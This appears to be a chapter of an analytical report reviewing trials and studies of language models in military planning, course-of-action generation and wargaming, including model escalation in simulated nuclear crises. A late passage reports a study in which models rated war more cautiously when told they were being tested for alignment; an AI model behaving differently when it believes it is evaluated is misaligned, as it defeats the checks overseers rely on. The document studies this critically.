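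The pair built their agents on a Palantir platform. One agent read the whole scenario and wrote the running estimates, tasks, facts and assumptions. Another took the role of an intelligence specialist and described the terrain and the enemy. A third, modelled on an executive officer, combined their work into a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned everything into slides.

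The experiment measured quality as "equivalence", with 100% meaning an exact match to the human staff's products. The AI brief scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. This measure is odd because it treats the students' brief as the answer key, so any improvement counts as a departure. The article describes the AI's mission statement as clearer than the students', for example. It describes no independent graders. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which are well behind current ones, so newer tools may already have reduced the problem of missing maps.

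The AI brief also lacked risk assessments. The article attributes this to gaps in the instructions, yet it lists risks among the first agent's duties. The assessments may have been lost at a later step, since the agent that wrote the slides received only the other agents' output, not the original documents, and so could not detect omissions.

The article counts the intelligence persona as a success because its written analysis closely matched the human staff's. The persona consisted of instructions, the intelligence annex, the base order and army doctrine, all given to a model. It could organise what the annex contained, but an experienced intelligence officer might also know that one of the annex's sources had been wrong before. The experiment didn't test for such knowledge. A team that uses a persona because it has no intelligence officer also has nobody well placed to check the result.

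According to the article, people must validate what the agents write, but its two-hour figure includes no time for this. If the pair had spent three more hours checking, they would have finished no sooner than the 14 students, though they would still have used only ten hours of officers' time. These results come from one trial at a school, which used the army's planning process rather than the joint one.

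Scale AI's 36% claim, which covers quality as well as speed, concerns joint planning more directly. But Scale AI has not published the design of its test, so readers can't tell how many teams took part, whether they were serving planners, what the control groups were allowed to use, who graded the work, or whether the time included checking it. The figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that teams worked 36% faster, which would cut a ten-hour job to about 7.4 hours, or that they took 36% less time, the more flattering reading used in Scale AI's advertisement, which would cut it to 6.4 hours.

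A saving of that size is believable, and smaller than the one at the army's staff college. The claim about quality is harder to accept without the details. MA-Bench can't confirm or refute it, because it has no human briefs for comparison and didn't test teams of people and models. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a white paper for NATO and European readers, leaves operational evidence to later papers. It also places the near-term benefit of AI planning in wargaming and simulation rather than in faster staff work. In *Agentic Warfare* (2026), also written for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker say that the Pentagon must still learn where AI adds value in planning and where it doesn't.

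### Who turns to the model

The US Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five exercises in the joint planning process in 2024–25, and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, examines the students' use of the tool through surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Use fell later, although students who kept using it reported better answers.

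Chapa and Cantu connect this pattern with divergent thinking, the search for many ideas before settling on a few. They may be right, but the pattern could also arise because mission analysis is the step with the most unfamiliar documents to read. Their article gives no usage figures, and it describes how often students used the tool and how they felt about it, not whether their analysis improved.

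Students were also keener to use the tool outside their own field. An army artillery officer said he turned to it much more readily when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant. Small groups also tended to settle questions by talking to each other. The last exercise was also larger than the earlier ones, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from expertise.

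This habit is useful because a model can quickly supply the basics to, for example, a gunner who suddenly has to plan fuel deliveries. But the gunner is less likely than a logistician to notice that the model has assumed the port has a working crane. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a particular danger. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with the model's at set points. The comparison can catch the assumption about the crane only if someone who knows about ports takes part.

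### Trying several framings

A staff can get every task and fact right and still misunderstand the problem. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, describes how planners there, Denzel included, used models to look for this kind of mistake. The account is rare evidence from real planning in a joint headquarters. Much of the work was on classified networks, where the team had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System.

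The planners wanted to define the roles, missions and functions of US Forces Japan, which handles military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy, often at once and under different authorities. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the headquarters' purpose, each of which gave one role priority and played down another. Because a new account took so little effort to produce, the team could generate several, find where each failed and ask why. The team then recommended that the commander stop looking for a single account and accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

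The method would also work for the island. One model-written framing might treat the operation as a shipping problem that calls for more ships, another as a port problem that calls for engineers, and a third as a confrontation at sea that calls for escorts. The shipping framing leaves out the crane, and the port framing leaves out the patrol boats. Comparing them side by side, the commander can ask what the force would do if it had the resources to address only one problem. If the staff had asked for a single framing, the model might have written a paragraph that mentioned all three problems without ranking them.

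Denzel regards that balanced paragraph as the main danger. Models make orderly plans easy to produce, so a staff can brief one before anybody has set priorities, and he has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as if it were a decision. In his view, someone with authority has to choose which objective matters most, however much data the staff has.

His example supports this only in part. He doesn't compare the team with one that worked without models, and experienced planners might have noticed the conflict between the roles anyway. He says that poor prompts or data did not cause the framings to fail, but he doesn't show how the team ruled that out. The recommendation also fits poorly with his argument that campaigns succeed by favouring some objectives over others. Keeping three roles lets the commander set priorities within each of them, but leaves open which role comes first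 when two need the same officers in the same week.

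## Courses of action: generating options and testing them

A course of action sets out who will do what, when, where, how and why. A language model can write one in seconds, so most of the staff's work is now finding out whether it would succeed.

### The five tests

Before spending time wargaming an option, a staff puts it through five quick tests. Sri Lanka Navy planning doctrine, for example, lists them as suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness.

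| Test | Question | In the island operation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would the option accomplish the mission? | Does it feed the islanders by day ten? | Judgement about the purpose, then calculation |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | Can four ships deliver eight loads in 240 hours? | Calculation, if the inputs are right |
| Acceptable | Is the likely gain worth the cost and risk? | Is a two-day saving worth more danger to the crews? | Judgement, helped by estimates of losses |
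| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Is a convoy at dawn really different from a convoy at noon? | Judgement about which differences matter |
| Complete | Does every unit have a task, and does the option cover the whole mission? | Who escorts the empty ships home? | A checklist, which catches most gaps |

Software works best for checking whether a course of action is feasible and complete. It can also estimate losses, but a person still has to decide whether those losses are acceptable and whether the option is lawful. Researchers have begun to test lawfulness separately. Whether the option is suitable depends on the purpose, which the government left out of its order.

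### Can the ships deliver in time?

Suppose the staff has now established that the four ships sail at 16 knots and take 12 hours to load and 24 to unload. The 480 nautical miles to the island then take 30 hours. A ship that makes *n* deliveries loads and unloads *n* times and crosses the sea lane 2*n* − 1 times, because it doesn't have to return after the last one. If each crossing takes *p* hours, the total time is

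T = 36n + (2n − 1)p

With a 30-hour crossing, two deliveries take 162 hours and three take 258, which is 18 hours too long. Each ship can therefore deliver twice, and the force lands 4 × 2 × 1,500 = 12,000 tonnes. Each ship has 78 hours left over for bad weather or waiting for escorts, but the plan still has no spare cargo.

Suppose a model's draft wrongly gives the crossing as 20 hours. Three deliveries would then take 208 hours, so the draft shows 18,000 tonnes delivered, 50% more than the order requires. A commander who believed this might lend one ship to another operation, since the other three would appear to deliver 13,500 tonnes when they would actually deliver 9,000.

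A third delivery fits once the crossing takes 26.4 hours or less, which requires a speed of about 18.2 knots. Overstating the speed by little more than two knots is therefore enough to add the same 6,000 undeliverable tonnes.

Dividing 480 nautical miles by the cargo ships' speed of 16 knots gives 30 hours, so a simple spreadsheet would show that the 20-hour figure is wrong. The model may have used the escorts' speed of 24 knots instead. A checking program that takes the speed from the same draft would also get 20 hours and miss the error, so it needs to take the speed from the ships' own records.

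The calculation also assumes that all four ships can unload at once. Suppose the port has only one usable berth. If each ship sails as soon as it is ready, the berth is in constant use from hour 42 to hour 234, and the last load is ashore only six hours before the deadline. Sailing in convoy is safer but no longer feasible, because the ships have to wait for each other. The second convoy arrives at hour 210 with 96 hours of unloading ahead of it, so less than 8,000 tonnes is ashore by day ten.

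Models are weak at collecting the facts about forces and resources used in the feasibility test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that briefs met only 41% of the requirements for analysing forces and resources.

### COA-GPT: a model writes, a person comments

The best-documented attempt to have a language model write courses of action comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind current models.

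The researchers wrote a standing prompt that gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and five sentences of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. The user adds the mission, a terrain description, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. The model then writes several options, each with a name, a summary and one command for every friendly unit, and software draws the moves on a map. The user picks an option and types in changes, and the model rewrites it. Once the user approves the result, the system simulates it and reports the score and losses.

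The prompt covers all five tests. One of them, completeness, requires every friendly unit to have a command, which software can verify. For the other four, the prompt requires the model to explain why its option passes, so the model is assessing its own work. The only outside check is the simulation, which runs after the user has approved the option.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The force gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. They generated five options with each version of the system and ran each option ten times.

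Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. A version that also received a map image only matched those systems. Two rounds of human comments raised the scores and made them steadier. The best version scored 3.4% lower on average than an expert human, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

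COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because it gave each unit one command at the start, while the human and the other AI systems could react throughout the battle. That put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, but the test was easy in another respect, because most of the enemy moved to fixed defensive positions and waited, and its one aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

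The scoring includes a judgement about acceptable losses. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed still earns ten points overall. The researchers in effect gave equal weight to losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one. A commander who valued friendly crews more highly would score COA-GPT lower.

The gain from human comments is also less impressive than it looks. Every option received the same two comments. The first was to have the aircraft attack the enemy aircraft. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split everyone else except the aircraft into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery, which is nearly a plan in itself. Because a person supplied the idea, the improvement shows only that the model could follow a good instruction.

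Two years later, the Army still describes COA-GPT as an experimental testbed. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that the system was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. Leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap its components without rebuilding it. The Army says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no performance figures. Future work will examine how such tools change the responsibilities of planning staffs. Gallitelli, who uses COA-GPT as a case study, wants it to remain a tool and not become the decision-maker.

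Other army trials have had mixed results. In a Dakota State University study, *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write options for a battalion. They trained a model further on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent, and it struggled to interpret data and handle graphics.

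Poor graphics matter because army planners work on maps. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. In the training exercise that the three captains described for the Modern War Institute, the plans officer wrote the options by hand. Newer models may do better, and other software could work out distances and lines of sight for them.

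### Adding a separate checker

COA-GPT's prompt shows why a separate checker is useful. In its sample option, one command belongs to an aviation unit but carries an infantry unit's number. A reader could easily miss this, but a simple program that compares the two numbers would catch it.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Zhengzhou University in China that splits the planning of an air attack among several agents. One looks for routes that avoid the defences. Another estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration. A third writes a timed plan for the bombers and fighters. An ordinary rule-based program then checks whether the plan breaks any limits on resources, timing or the order of actions. If it does, the program reports the violation, the planning agent repairs that part, and the program checks again. Finally, a simulator plays the plan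 against an opponent.

Against a simple opponent, plans from the full system succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for plans that a single model wrote in one step. Average losses were 1.33 aircraft, compared with 2.28 for the single model. When the researchers removed the agent that finds routes, success fell to 65%, below the single model's rate. They did not report a test without the rule-based checker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from dividing the work.

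A staff that tests its plans only against a weak opponent can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In the easier of two scenarios, plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time when a general-purpose language model ran the defence, but only 48% of the time against an opponent that the researchers had trained on the simulator's battles.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model, human experts and the simulator rank seven plans. They conclude that reading a plan can't replace simulating it, but the experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans. The language model did less well. It ranked one plan fourth that suffered severe losses in the simulation and came sixth. These rankings need some caution because Plan 7 came last in the simulation, while elsewhere the paper reports that a plan also numbered 7 had the highest success rate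 of seven plans against the trained opponent.

All this took place in a two-dimensional simulator in which a battle lasts at most 20 seconds of simulated time, far shorter than a ten-day operation. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore have similarly connected a language-model assistant for analysing courses of action to a military simulation made by the company CAE, but they call it a proof of concept. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* notes that security rules and commercial secrecy keep most evaluations of complete systems out of public view.

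A checker also applies only the rules someone wrote for it. A program that checks speed, distance and loading time would approve the island convoy unless a planner had thought to add a check on the number of berths.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with AI tools in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are mainly battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Software developers work beside them and build the tools during the experiments.

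The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. ExecutiveGov reported that battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototypes. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without increasing mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The crews had already had some practice when they used the prototypes, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

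In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The tools generated ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, which made the tools roughly 400 times as fast per option. But some of the tools' options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Such an option looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the sensor works.

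The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and describes the software as about as accurate as people. Claude's remarks don't contradict this if people also proposed many unworkable options. Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

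The tools' speed advantage shrinks if someone has to check the options. If an expert needs one minute to check each option, whoever wrote it, the tools' ten options would take about ten minutes to write and check, and the staff's three about 19. The tools would then be about six times as fast per option, rather than 400 times. That is still a large saving, but further gains would have to come from faster checking, because the tools already write options almost instantly.

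The Nellis result that Richards and Arrington cite came from DASH-3, in September 2025, where 97% of the machine's options were viable, compared with 48% of the humans'. The task was harder than in DASH-2. For example, a bomber might be able to attack from several directions, each requiring different refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

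The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes the human participants in general, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* gives scores for the other tools. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

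Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the winning company had also standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings for its software. The human participants had received the same 20 or so pages, but they had to remember them under deliberate time pressure. Most specialised in air operations, and some problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift, were far from their usual work. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

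The result still has some value, since wars also give tired people unfamiliar problems, but it applies to specialists working outside their field for an hour. To get the same performance from the tool, a headquarters would need someone to prepare its data as thoroughly as the company did, and to keep doing so as the situation changed.

DASH-3 also doesn't show that developers have fixed the mistake about clouds, because its simulation couldn't fully represent weather. People added weather effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays.

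The public accounts do not establish whether the tools were language models, and the Air Force did not name the companies. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations and warned that language models might not be trained on military jargon. His remarks suggest that some tools may have used language models, but a conventional program that searches through combinations of weapons and routes could also produce options at this speed. DASH is therefore evidence about planning software in general, and the 97% can't be treated as a score for language models.

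The tasks were also tactical. A battle manager chooses which aircraft, weapon and tanker to use against a particular problem, while a joint headquarters has to combine ports, ships and allies over days or weeks. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

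Since then, the Air Force has combined several tools. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, one tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the available weapons and other capabilities, and a third added the support they would need. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain who said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

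In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reports that the latest DASH took a small step towards joint work by putting a Space Force member in charge of a crew alongside Air Force battle managers. The experiment tested whether people in the two services face the same problems of command, and the organisers concluded that they do. This may not hold for a port commander or a diplomat.

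### Many options or one idea

In DASH-2, tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The amount of choice this gives a commander depends on how those 300 solutions differ.

The island convoy shows how easily the number of options can grow. The four ships can leave harbour in 24 different orders. With three possible routes and four possible departure times, that makes 288 options, and every one of them sends cargo ships to the main port. If the port's only large crane breaks, all 288 fail. None of them involves landing supplies on a beach, flying in the food first or asking the government for two more days.

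Ohlund argues convincingly that variations of this kind are useful in a battle. Each direction of attack has its own risks, and a commander with several options ready can switch if a new air-defence battery appears on one route. The 288 convoy options would help in the same way if the commander had already chosen to send a convoy.

Senior leaders need options that differ on basic questions, such as whether to send ships at all, and not only on details such as convoy timetables. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* replaced the 2011 manual, it began to require combatant commands, the highest US joint headquarters, to provide several feasible options so that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could choose between them.

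Research offers little evidence on whether models provide this kind of variety. The Marine staff college's trial, described in War on the Rocks, found models most obviously useful for divergent thinking, but it didn't measure how different their ideas were. The published DASH results give the number of options and how many were viable, but not how they differed. COA-GPT offers indirect evidence, because its game is mostly deterministic and so scores varied because the options differed. After the human comments, the average score rose and the scores varied less, probably because every option had received the same instructions. A commander who wants variety should therefore look at the first drafts before commenting on them.

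Planners can check for variety by writing beside each option the event most likely to defeat it. If "the crane breaks" appears beside all of them, the staff has only one idea. Planners can also ask a model for an option that avoids the main port, one that uses no ships, and one that assumes a later deadline. Some of the answers will be infeasible, but even those can show which limit rules them out. The planners have to decide which limits to relax, though, and if an earlier draft recorded the main port as a fact, they may not think to plan without it.

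## Wargaming: playing a plan against an opponent

A course of action can pass all five tests and still fail once an opponent reacts to it. A planning wargame lets the staff find such a failure on paper and change the plan.

### How the game works

NATO devotes an annex of AJP-5 to the method. In each cycle, the friendly force acts, the opponent reacts, and the friendly force counters. Everyone then stops while liaison officers from the component headquarters and other specialists explain what the moves would mean in their fields, and assessment staff say which effects the force has achieved. A referee decides the outcome, which sets the conditions for the next cycle, and each team's scribe notes what has to change.

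The notes from a wargame matter more than who won. NATO wants the staff to record corrections to the course of action, extra forces it needs, estimated casualties, new risks, and decision points, which are moments when the commander will have to choose between alternatives. The staff then uses these findings to compare the options.

Few staffs have time to play a whole operation, so the annex offers three ways to choose which parts to play. Playing phase by phase suits the way people think, but it draws players into tactical detail. A game built around the conditions the plan must achieve takes less time, but may leave out the opponent's most likely or most dangerous course. Playing area by area works for a large theatre, but players can lose sight of how the services fit together. If a model can supply moves quickly, a staff could have time to try more than one of these methods.

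### Games, simulations and role-play

In a physics-based simulation, software computes movement, detection and damage from equations and data, and nobody has to make decisions while it runs. NATO treats such calculations as an optional aid to a wargame. They show trends, which are only as reliable as the input data. An educational game is meant to train its players, so it can succeed even if the plan is absurd. Researchers also run analytical games, which put people in a simulated crisis to study how they make decisions. In role-play by a language model, the model writes what a leader or commander would do, and sometimes both sides' moves and the outcome.

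*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that wargames played entirely by models rest on a category error, because wargames are a way to study human judgement under pressure and a model's moves are data about the model. This is a good objection to using models as subjects in research on human leaders. It has less force against a planning wargame, which looks for flaws in a plan, because a flaw exists whoever points it out. But the objection applies again if planners treat the model's moves as evidence of what a human opponent will do.

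### Two moves on the sea lane

Suppose the relief staff is testing the escorted convoy, assuming it sails at 16 knots and all four ships can unload at once. One language model plays the opponent and judges the results.

In the first cycle, the convoy sails with every escort the force has. The opponent, played by the model, leaves it alone until the ships are a few hours from the island, then announces that it has mined the approach to the main port. The claim may be false, but the ships can't enter until someone has searched the channel, and the plan includes no minehunters. As its counteraction, the staff adds minehunters, sends them ahead of the convoy, and works out a decision point. The convoy should arrive at hour 42 and has 78 hours to spare. If the channel is still closed at hour 120, the second delivery will miss the deadline, so by then the commander must have chosen another landing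 place or asked the government for more time.

This finding is useful even if the real opponent would never make such an announcement, because it depends on the missing minehunters and the 78 hours, and the staff can check both. Intelligence officers can say whether the opponent has mines.

In the second cycle, the convoy returns with its second load, and the opponent sends six missile-armed patrol boats at night. The model rules that the escorts repel the attack and that one cargo ship, lightly damaged, arrives six hours late. This sounds moderate and professional, and a tired scribe might enter it under estimated casualties. Suppose, though, that each boat fires two missiles, and that the escorts stop each missile with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

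1 − q¹²

That chance is about 22% if *q* is 0.98 and about 72% if *q* is 0.90. Neither *q* nor the number of missiles appeared in the model's answer or its documents. If one loaded ship sinks, only 10,500 tonnes reach the island. The staff should strike out the verdict and ask the naval headquarters how well the escorts can stop missiles in the dark.

The central difficulty with using models in wargames is that they can play a plausible opponent without predicting what the real one would do, and their well-written verdicts may not be based on any account of combat.

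### The jobs a model can take

| Job | Valid use | Invalid use |
|---|---|---|
| Building the scenario | Drafting events and messages from documents the staff supplies | Inventing a fact about the real port that ends up in the plan |
| Playing the opponent | Proposing moves the plan should survive | Forecasting which move the opponent will choose |
| Playing advisers | Raising questions a logistician or lawyer might ask | Replacing a naval headquarters that knows which of its ships are broken |
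| Judging outcomes | Applying written rules, or reporting a simulation's result | Deciding who wins a fight from the story so far |
| Summarising | Sorting the scribes' notes, with a pointer to each original | Replacing the notes, so that nobody can spot an omission |

Panda and Reddie think language models are most immediately useful for building scenarios. Between rounds, the people running a game must quickly turn every team's orders into a new situation. Models could draft these updates, prepare answers to likely questions from players, and look for contradictions before play begins. Panda and Reddie would also let models help a human team think through an adversary's responses. An invented harbour does no harm in a research game if it is consistent, but a planning wargame uses the real harbour, so the staff has to mark everything the model made up.

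Umpires have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom they should have. In the 1820s, players of the early wargame Kriegsspiel settled fights with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers now use "rigid adjudication" to mean judging by fixed rules and "free adjudication" to mean judging by professional opinion. In "semi-rigid adjudication", the rules give a result that the umpire may overrule.

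In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested these methods with AI judges on 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a cyber incident. Each player stated the odds of success, the judge turned them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and ran each judge twice. On the second run, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed when the judge could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16% changed when it set the number itself.

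A planner who asks a chatbot what happens next is using free adjudication. If the staff reran the judge on a game with twenty rulings, about three would be reversed at Epstein's rate, and because each result sets up the next cycle, the two games could end very differently. Totals can hide changed rulings. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, so 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings.

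Epstein measured whether rulings were stable, but not whether they were right. A judge with the wrong idea of how missiles work could still be consistent. For combat, it is better to have a simulation or an agreed table produce the result and let the model explain it.

The best evidence here on summaries comes from *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), by Zhang and Li of the China Electronics Technology Group. They had models turn data from simulated battles into reports, using either a single prompt or a method that split the work into steps and gave calculations and charts to other software. Three human readers scored the reports covering repeated trials of one case. Depending on the model, single-prompt reports scored between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 10, and stepwise reports between 7.4 and 7.8. The scores combine several qualities, with accuracy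 counting for 30% and attractive layout for 20%, so they don't measure how many figures were wrong. Zhang and Li did not include reports by human analysts.

### Models in simulated crises

The best-known studies of models as players put them in charge of governments, well above the level of a joint headquarters. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run nations that could negotiate trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed early escalation, although peaceful actions were more common and violent ones were rare outliers. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly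 more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The failure to distinguish between opponents would matter most in a planning wargame. All these models are now obsolete, so the two studies are best treated as the start of the research.

Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models at greater length. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The roughly 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

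At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to strategic nuclear threats. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from that of the scenario.

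The game's rules explain some of this. They rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side escalated further. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which always moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, as Payne also reports.

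According to the post, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because the two sides together took about 31 actions in an average game. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. The 95% therefore partly reflects the length of the games. The absence of concessions is harder to explain away. Neither side ever chose to make one, so accidents can't have caused it.

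Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalated because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and the rules of Payne's game would also have encouraged a model to escalate.

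### People and models as players

Few studies put people and current models through the same game. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and action menus that groups of US students had used in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%. That is hardly better than chance, since each menu had three to six actions and picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

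The students weren't officers, and a model that disagreed with them may have chosen better. But this result doesn't support using a model to predict a human opponent's third or fourth move. The models' explanations were also mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning, so a model playing the opponent could make a weak plan look safe.

Models can also be predictable. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. People beat the language models, which divided their forces in more stereotyped ways. One reason to play a wargame is that a real opponent may do something odd. A weak simulated opponent can hide that danger, as it did with Huang and colleagues' air-attack plans.

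### What a prompt can change

Payne worries more about models' advice than about launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already help shape human strategists' discussions. Later studies have changed his design instead of repeating it, and they show how much a model's advice can depend on wording.

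Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a state on one final move. Only that state had nuclear weapons, a launch was certain to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In the version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 recommended one at least 93% of the time in every language. When the English prompt also told Sonnet to write its analysis in English, which it had presumably been doing already, its rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Few staff officers would expect an instruction about the language of the analysis to change the recommendation.

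Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Probability of success had been the strongest influence on the ratings of 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties were the strongest influence for 12. An armed force that used such a sentence when screening models could approve one that behaves quite differently when planners use it.

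*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar effect in a game about Greenland, where a framing that emphasised coercion made all eight models escalate more and one that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. Answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about escalation five times each, and all five answers were the same for only 43% of the questions.

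The relief staff might fairly describe its opponent either as a commander who must stop the supplies before day ten or as a government that wants to look firm without fighting a stronger power. Given the first description, the model will probably send the patrol boats, and the deadline in the prompt may itself push it towards force, as deadlines seem to have done with GPT-5.2. Given the second, it might offer to let the ships pass if its coastguard can inspect them. The convoy has no instructions for such an offer, a gap the staff would have missed if it had used only the first description. The staff's own government would have to decide whether to accept.

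Planners should have the model play the opponent several times with different aims, and keep each prompt with the moves it produced. They shouldn't treat how often a move appears as the probability that a real opponent would make it. If the model attacks in seven runs out of ten, that rate reflects the model and the prompt, and the chance of a real attack could be 5% or 95%.

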